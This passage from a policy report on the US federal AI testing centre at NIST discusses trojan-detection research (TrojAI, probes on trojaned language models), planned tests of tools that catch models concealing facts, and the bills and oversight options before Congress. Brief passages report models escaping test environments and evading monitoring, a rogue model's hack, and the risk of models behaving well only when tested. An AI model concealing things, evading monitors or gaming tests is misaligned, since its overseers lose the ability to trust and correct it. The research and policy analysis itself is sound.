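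This last conclusion rests on only 194 of the 19,264 models, the 1% that came from the language model rounds. One of those rounds had just 12 hidden models. A detector that tossed a coin would get at least nine of them right about 7% of the time, so a good score there means little. A later round had 136 hidden models, on which guessing would practically never reach the same success rate.

### Checking what an interpretability method detects

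One testing team's own experiment shows why an interpretability method needs a sceptical tester. The team trained linear probes on 40 language models containing trojans. These probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and judge whether the trojan is active. The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a triggered input above a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score of the best probe for each trojan was 0.993.

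On the face of it, probes find trojans almost every time. Several details make the result less impressive:

- The team already knew the triggers, because it needed examples of triggered inputs to train the probes. A defender who receives a suspicious model has no such examples.
- Some of the probes' success had nothing to do with the model's inner workings. In one version of the experiment they did quite well even on the raw input, before the model had processed it, most likely because they simply recognised the trigger words. The team then added the last word of the trigger to the clean texts. Probes on the raw input fell to guessing, while those a few layers further in still worked.
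- The score depended heavily on how the trojan had gone in. If the training examples had put the bad response straight after the trigger, the average was 0.998. If the response could come anywhere later in the text, it was 0.865.

The experiment shows that a model's activations carry a signal of the trojan from about the fourth layer on, but not that a probe could find an unknown trojan. A researcher who wanted to promote the method or get the next grant could have reported only the 0.993.

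The programme also tested whether people can understand the output. One team built a tool that turns a recovered trigger into a recognisable picture, and entered it in a 2024 competition. The organisers showed the pictures to 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Of these, 92% chose correctly for a trigger in the shape of a clownfish, but 5% did for one based on the texture of elephant skin, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The tool still had the second-highest average in the competition.

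An interpretability project under AI Forge could use the same division of labour. Suppose a university team funded by DARPA builds a tool that it says detects when a model is hiding something from its user. The centre could take an open-weight model and train 100 versions of it. Half would be trained to conceal a particular fact under certain conditions. The other half would get as much extra training on harmless material, because otherwise the tool might only be detecting retraining. The centre would run the tool on all 100 without telling the team which were which, and count how many of the concealing models the tool caught at a fixed rate of false alarms.

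It would then repeat the test on a model from a different developer, because TrojAI's detectors generalized so poorly. If the tool caught 90% of the concealers in one family of models and 55% in the other, DARPA would have good reason to fund another year of work, but not to let anyone rely on the tool yet. The public would learn the results at the same time as DARPA.

The weak point is that the centre would be testing for behaviours it had planted itself. A model that learned to conceal things by accident in ordinary training may do it quite differently. TrojAI had the same difficulty. In one language model round, the testers included a trojan only if it worked more than 95% of the time, so the scores from that round give little evidence about triggers that work only occasionally. NIST warns on the leaderboard's website that a score applies only to its data set and doesn't measure a detector's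 general quality.

The tester does not have to be a government body either. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is funding a contest in which some teams make language models deceive and others try to catch them with interpretability tools, without knowing the deceptions in advance. A philanthropy does not answer to the Commerce Secretary and can publish what it likes. The centre could add experience with the strongest unreleased models, if the companies agree to such tests, and a reference test that outlasts any one funder's contest.

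### What a hand-over needs

TrojAI worked as a handover mostly because IARPA and NIST settled the practical details at the start. IARPA funded the work and set the aim, NIST held the answers and ran the tests, and both accepted that the scores would be public. NIST also gave every team the same template for packaging its software and required a fixed format for official entries, so that a detector would still run after the team had moved on. Without such rules, a research agency ends up with papers and code that runs only on its author's computer.

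TRAINS, the taskforce on national security testing that the centre chairs, reverses the arrangement in TrojAI, where inventions went to NIST for testing. In TRAINS, the centre gets the companies' models and brings in specialists who can judge them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from November 2024, listed the founding members' contributions as expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Ten of the Energy Department's laboratories joined at the start, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The members were to develop new tests and attack models together, on subjects from nuclear and radiological security to conventional military capabilities.

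An arrangement like this needs at least three things that TrojAI did not need. First, the companies must allow it, as they do in the centre's agreements. According to NIST slides, developers also waive their terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards, and a chemist at an Energy Department laboratory would need the same waiver. Second, the specialists need clearances and a classified place to work. The third and most difficult requirement is that the members agree on who may see the results. Member agencies can use the findings in their own work, which is a fair reward for lending experts but is not the same as publishing them.

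The TRAINS taskforce most likely still exists, but it is hard to tell whether it is active. In early May 2026, NIST reported that the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, and NIST's announcement of the May agreements described evaluators who regularly gave feedback through it. Nothing public since then shows it at work. The centre's current page lists coordinating tests with other departments among the centre's tasks but doesn't mention TRAINS. The June order gave cyber testing to a group led by others, and the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned, so the taskforce probably now has a smaller role in cyber matters and an acting chair who also runs NIST. NIST's notices never included any of the taskforce's findings, so an outsider couldn't easily notice if it had stopped.

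TrojAI has ended, but its data are still in use. AI Forge, which the centre co-sponsors, is taking applications, with new rounds expected about every six months. It is the only one of the three arrangements that is certainly active, but it has produced the least so far.

### The case against relying on mission agencies

Mission agencies favour their own uses. Of the 13 government sponsors on AI Forge's website, 11 are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are the NSF and the centre. The guide reflects their priorities. One challenge, on models that keep learning after release, is based on the view that the "operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and its goal is to make such learning secure. Many safety researchers would first want to study whether to allow it at all, since a model that changes is no longer the one that was tested. In several other challenges,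 the new safeguard must not slow down the mission.

The objection is weaker for the methods than for the choice of problems. A technique that finds the cause of a model's decision works on a hospital's model as well as on the army's. AI Forge also expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so anyone will be able to use it. But DARPA won't list a problem just because it worries parents or patients. Participation is also restricted, since only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project and the national laboratories may not take part.

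Classification is a problem mostly when it is optional. Under the June order, as published in the Federal Register, testers share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer could learn that its model is over the threshold without learning which test it failed, and a university would probably learn nothing. This secrecy is unavoidable for live weaknesses in foreign networks, but it is harder to see why the general method, or the number of models over the threshold, has to be secret.

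TrojAI is the best evidence that an intelligence agency can work in the open. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced more than 150 publications, and that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who weren't part of it, had used its data. He has an interest in saying so, but the programme's final report is easier to believe because it also records that outside researchers took part less than IARPA had hoped.

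The hardest objection to answer is that nobody is willing to take responsibility for some safety research. DARPA justifies AI Forge on the grounds that companies neglect problems with no quick commercial payoff, but the program covers only those that matter to national security. Whether long conversations with a chatbot make a troubled person worse is not a military question, and companies are not eager to publish on it. The NSF could fund such research, but in AI Forge it has signed on to a list of challenges that defence and intelligence officials helped write.

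The same problem is more acute in incident analysis. If a criminal uses AI to break into a water company, CISA has a clear interest. The June order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and check software flaws and help distribute fixes. Neither CISA nor the clearinghouse has any reason to investigate an AI agent that misread an instruction and wiped a hospital's records with no attacker involved. The centre could define what counts as an incident and compare cases that companies report voluntarily, but no agency can currently make a company hand over its records just because a failure involved AI.

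## Proposals to change the centre's mandate

In 2026, members of both parties in Congress largely agreed that the centre should have a basis in law. They have not agreed on whether anyone should have the power to compel cooperation from the companies whose models it tests. Their proposals range from doubling the centre's budget to shutting down dangerous models.

### The House bill

Representative Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026. A week later the House Science Committee advanced it by 29 votes to none. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the revised text that members worked from, the Commerce Secretary would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Its director would:

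- evaluate and improve defences against attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of models;
- make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security;
- assess American systems and those from adversary countries;
- help NIST's laboratories to develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them.

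The centre already does most of this. The bill would change more about its relations with companies and with the rest of the government.

Anything a company gave the director would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. AI companies would get the same protection Congress already gives companies that share information with NIST about cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The restriction on government use might also stop the Commerce Department from basing an export ban on something a company had told the centre. It would not have protected Anthropic's models in June, because officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon's researchers.

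The secrecy clause covers information that a company provides. A score that the centre's own staff obtained probably falls outside it, but a company's lawyers could argue that a score for an unreleased model reveals something the company provided. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so an order to pause reports, like the one newspapers described in June, would still be lawful.

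The director would get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would give the centre a voice in decisions like the one in June without moving its leaders to the White House. The director would gain no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. They would also have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the Secretary could still remove a director after four days.

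The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's official rate. That rate is a little under $300,000, roughly the bottom of the base pay range for research posts at leading AI developers. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, double the centre's current funding but less than the roughly $27 million that the White House requested for 2027. The whole section would expire five years after enactment, which would be before the authorised funding ends if the bill passed soon.

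Obernolte's changes to his first version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, went further than the committee's description of them as "conforming and technical" would suggest. The first version required the director to publish standards and guidelines and to consult AI developers beforehand. Obernolte dropped both duties from the revised text. He added instructions to consult small businesses, academics and nonprofits, and to put the centre's publications through NIST's internal review where practicable. He also widened the subject from frontier systems to any AI system with implications for national or economic security.

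According to the House Science Committee, members then adopted three amendments that bear on safety research. Representative Foster's covers standards for AI agents, and Representative Foushee's adds research on explaining and interpreting models. Representative Whitesides's, which may matter most, directs the centre to assess trends in AI research done by AI systems. This would give the centre good reason to ask developers for the kind of internal data that Anthropic showed METR, though it could not require them to share it. Foushee also proposed assessments of AI's safety for children but withdrew the amendment, so there would still be no part of the government clearly responsible for addressing harms to ordinary users.

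As of mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on H.R. 9363 after the committee's vote. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Unless leaders attach H.R. 9363 to a larger bill in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The Senate bill

Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) took a different approach in the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

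| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Measure risks to national and economic security | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Public or volunteered information, plus a voluntary test programme run with the Energy Department |
| Companies' confidential data | Public only with consent, and no government may use them to regulate | Only the company and the centre may see them |
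| New enforcement power | None | None |
| Money for the centre | Up to $20 million a year | No sum in the section that creates it |
| End date | Five years after enactment | None for the centre, seven years for the test programme |

Young and Cantwell would give the centre, which has 15 to 20 staff, a permanent place in the NIST Act and 17 functions. These include methods for labelling AI-made images, best practices for guarding against AI-assisted weapons, a list of occupations that need training, and ways to combat fraud with AI.

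The secrecy rule would cause more trouble, because the centre relies on specialists from other agencies. Only the company and the centre could see material the company had marked confidential, so a chemist at an Energy Department laboratory could not. The test programme has the same flaw, because the Energy Department would run it jointly with NIST but only NIST and the company could see the company's confidential material. Under the House bill, the centre could show such material to other agencies' experts as long as nobody published it or used it for regulation.

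The Senate bill is somewhat better for industry-wide statistics, because the centre could publish aggregated figures that do not identify any company, such as an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. With only five developers, however, any four that shared their figures could work out the fifth's from the average.

### Keeping the mandate and paying for it

At the committee's meeting, Obernolte called the $20 million a year that his own bill authorises "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needs. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap of 15 experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted more money too but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

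The argument for this option is that the centre most urgently needs people. Five developers already let it test their models, and legal powers would not help if it had nobody to run the tests. Cantwell and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made a similar point in an October letter to the White House's science director and the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or took other unexpected actions. They asked the administration to give the centre the budget and expertise to keep up, and wanted private testers to supplement the government's.

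The estimated cost per person once NIST had filled its planned posts was about $520,000. At that rate, $20 million would support nearly 40 people and $100 million about 190. An uplift trial with 890 participants would take almost half of the centre's current budget, but less than 5% of a $100 million budget. The grants in the White House's request for 2027 would pay for two or three university projects. If the centre had $100 million and spent 12% of it on grants, as NIST's laboratories did in 2025, it could fund about 40 projects a year. That would be enough to start small programmes on interpretability and the control of AI agents.

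Expanding the centre would not make any research harder unless Congress took the money from NIST's other laboratories, whose chemists and statisticians the centre needs. But a larger staff would still depend on developers for time to test models. With 190 people but only ten days before a launch, the centre could not finish a two-month trial, though it could prepare tests in advance and run several evaluations at once. Growth would also be slow, since NIST committed only about three-quarters of its AI money in 2025.

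### A separate agency

H.R. 9363 would permit, but not require, the Secretary to study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The study would not consider moving it outside the department. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence as part of their proposed ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That department would enforce a ban, so it is only loosely comparable to a testing agency.

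The main argument for making the centre a separate agency is that its work has moved far from the rest of NIST's. An agency would have its own line in the budget, so it would not compete for money with NIST's work on atomic clocks and building materials. Its head could plan a five-year project, hire under pay rules written for the agency and speak to Congress directly. Cars, aircraft and medicines all have agencies of their own, and AI is arguably as important.

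An agency within the Commerce Department would still answer to the Secretary, who also promotes American exports. Moving it out of the department might not make it much more independent. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If they are right, Congress can no longer reliably protect an agency's head from being dismissed over an unwelcome report.

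A separate agency could more easily run long projects and a proper grants programme. Measurement research would suffer at first, because the staff would lose NIST's editorial review, some of the trust that its name carries and daily contact with its statisticians and chemists. They would probably also spend a year or two arranging offices, contracts and security clearances.

A federally funded research centre would be a compromise. Such centres are private organisations that work mainly for the government under long contracts, as Los Alamos does for the Energy Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department that would advance the science of AI, including measurement, and recruit from the same pool as industry. NIST has sponsored a similar centre for cybersecurity, run by MITRE,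 since 2014. An AI centre would solve the pay problem better than 15 special posts would, and its researchers could spend years on a new interpretability method. But the department would still choose its tasks and could limit what it published.

### Compulsory tests and audits

Obernolte also wrote the main proposals for mandatory requirements on developers. In June he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and reports on the risks of their models, and retain a licensed private auditor to check that they complied. The centre would certify the auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that companies could face civil penalties for breaking key obligations. So the draft would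 place obligations on developers without giving the centre power over them.

In July he introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set requirements based on the developer's size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The same month, a hack by a rogue OpenAI model led House members to propose letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

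Supporters of mandatory testing can point out that a voluntary system works worst for the most dangerous models. A developer with a dangerous model and a launch date has the most to lose from a thorough test, and it can currently choose how many days the testers get and which version they see. Garcia and Siegel Singh note that nobody lets a drug company certify its own medicine or an aircraft maker skip independent tests.

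Researchers would gain most in studying accidents and rare failures. If developers had to report accidents, researchers could count how often agents damage systems, which no test before release can measure. If all large developers had to submit models on equal terms, researchers could compare their safeguards at the same stage of development.

Giving the centre's tests legal force would make its other research harder, even if the tests were good. A company facing a fine for failing a test would demand to see the questions, which the centre keeps secret. Tests with legal force are also slow to change. NIST published FIPS 140-2, the security standard for encryption products that federal agencies buy, in 2001 and did not replace it until 2019, while most AI benchmarks are out of date within a year or two. If the centre also had to certify auditors, its staff would spend time inspecting them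 and defending refusals in court instead of improving the tests.

Industry, civil society and labour groups have all opposed the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override many state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

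### An independent clearinghouse

Garcia and Siegel Singh would put evaluation in the hands of accredited private auditors, with a new federal clearinghouse to oversee them. Their main objection to the present system is that companies either test their own models or pick the firm that does. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle. Under their plan:

1. The clearinghouse sets minimum standards for auditors and accredits those that meet them.
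2. Developers that opt in pay fees, which finance the auditors.
3. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse chooses the auditor.

The advocacy group Fathom makes a related case in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It argues that government cannot keep up with AI and that nobody should expect companies to evaluate their own work. It also claims that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have recently come to support independent verification.

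NIST has useful experience accrediting private laboratories to test encryption products. NIST and Canada's cybersecurity agency review the results before issuing a certificate. Federal agencies may not rely on uncertified products to protect sensitive information, so vendors tolerate the process. But the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement Garcia and Siegel Singh want to avoid.

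Because the clearinghouse would be opt-in, developers could leave it. If five developers paid equal fees and one left, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income. Each developer would therefore keep some leverage, though less than a customer that can replace its auditor. The plan would also shift the problem of political independence to the clearinghouse rather than solve it, since somebody in government would have to appoint its leaders.

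Accrediting a group of auditors would let the centre study how widely they disagree, which would be valuable because nobody knows. The centre could plant a hidden behaviour in an open-weight model, send the model to ten auditors and see how many found it. Metrologists routinely compare laboratories in this way. However, ten auditors are more likely than one to leak secret test questions. If auditors took over pre-release testing, the centre's staff would also lose their experience with the strongest models and slowly become worse at judging the auditors.

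### The case for a smaller role

Some officials object in principle to government control over AI. When Secretary Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them in September 2026. Neither man called for closing the centre, and the administration has asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget.

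Their objection can still apply to a body that only measures. A voluntary test can become expected, and companies that skip it then look suspect. Legislatures and buyers can turn a voluntary guide into a requirement. Cooperating on tests did not protect Anthropic in June. Someone who distrusts government control could reasonably conclude that the safest centre is one that writes guides and never works with unreleased models. The five-year end date in the House bill is a milder safeguard, because Congress would have to decide again whether to keep the centre.

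A centre reduced to writing guides could still work on statistics, benchmarks and protocols for uplift trials. It would no longer run the tests of unreleased models in which specialists with security clearances judge the answers, and private evaluators could not easily replace those tests. Closing the centre would save about 0.5% of NIST's budget.

### Whether enforcement would end cooperation

Companies' past support for a centre at NIST gives some reason to fear that enforcement would drive them away. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI as endorsers of an earlier bill to put such a centre into law. The companies may well have supported it partly because it was an alternative to regulation. That centre would have promoted evaluation of the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, words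 that Obernolte's 2026 bill leaves out of its statement of purpose.

Aviation offers better evidence about what people tell a regulator. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but the airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing names. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in about two million reports. Cooperation recovered because the reports went to NASA, and the FAA kept its powers.

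Regulators in other fields rely little on companies' candour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, buys cars for its crash tests from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot supply a specially prepared one. The centre can similarly buy access to a model already on sale, but not to an unreleased one.

Enforcement can also make a test less reliable. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency had the power to test and punish, and the penalties gave Volkswagen a reason to cheat. An AI developer could cause the same problem unintentionally, because training a model to pass a compulsory test could teach it to behave well only when it recognises that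 it is being tested.

The European Union is trying compulsion on the same companies. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks must give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reported. All five developers that have agreements with the American centre signed at least the safety chapter of that code, while Meta, which has no such agreement, refused to sign. The threat of enforcement in Europe did not stop the five from cooperating in Washington, and xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made their American agreements after signing the European code. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because signing is easy and the European powers are only four months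 old. It is also of little use in judging whether engineers speak more carefully to European officials than to American ones.

The centre would therefore probably keep its access to models if it gained enforcement power. Officials can check whether a company has delivered a model, so a law can require it. It is much harder to compel an engineer to mention an odd result that nobody thought to ask about, and the centre would lose that kind of information first. Congress could protect this voluntary sharing by giving another agency the power to demand models and incident records, while the centre ran tests and received what companies volunteered.

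The House bill's ban on regulatory use is a reasonable start on that separation, but it is too broad. Unlike the aviation system, it has no exception for accidents or crimes. Read literally, it covers any information a company has shared with the director, even if a state obtained the same information under its own law. A developer could send the centre its records of a serious incident and then argue that California may not act on them. Obernolte's draft of 16 June preserved existing duties to report to federal and state agencies, but the revised text left that clause out.
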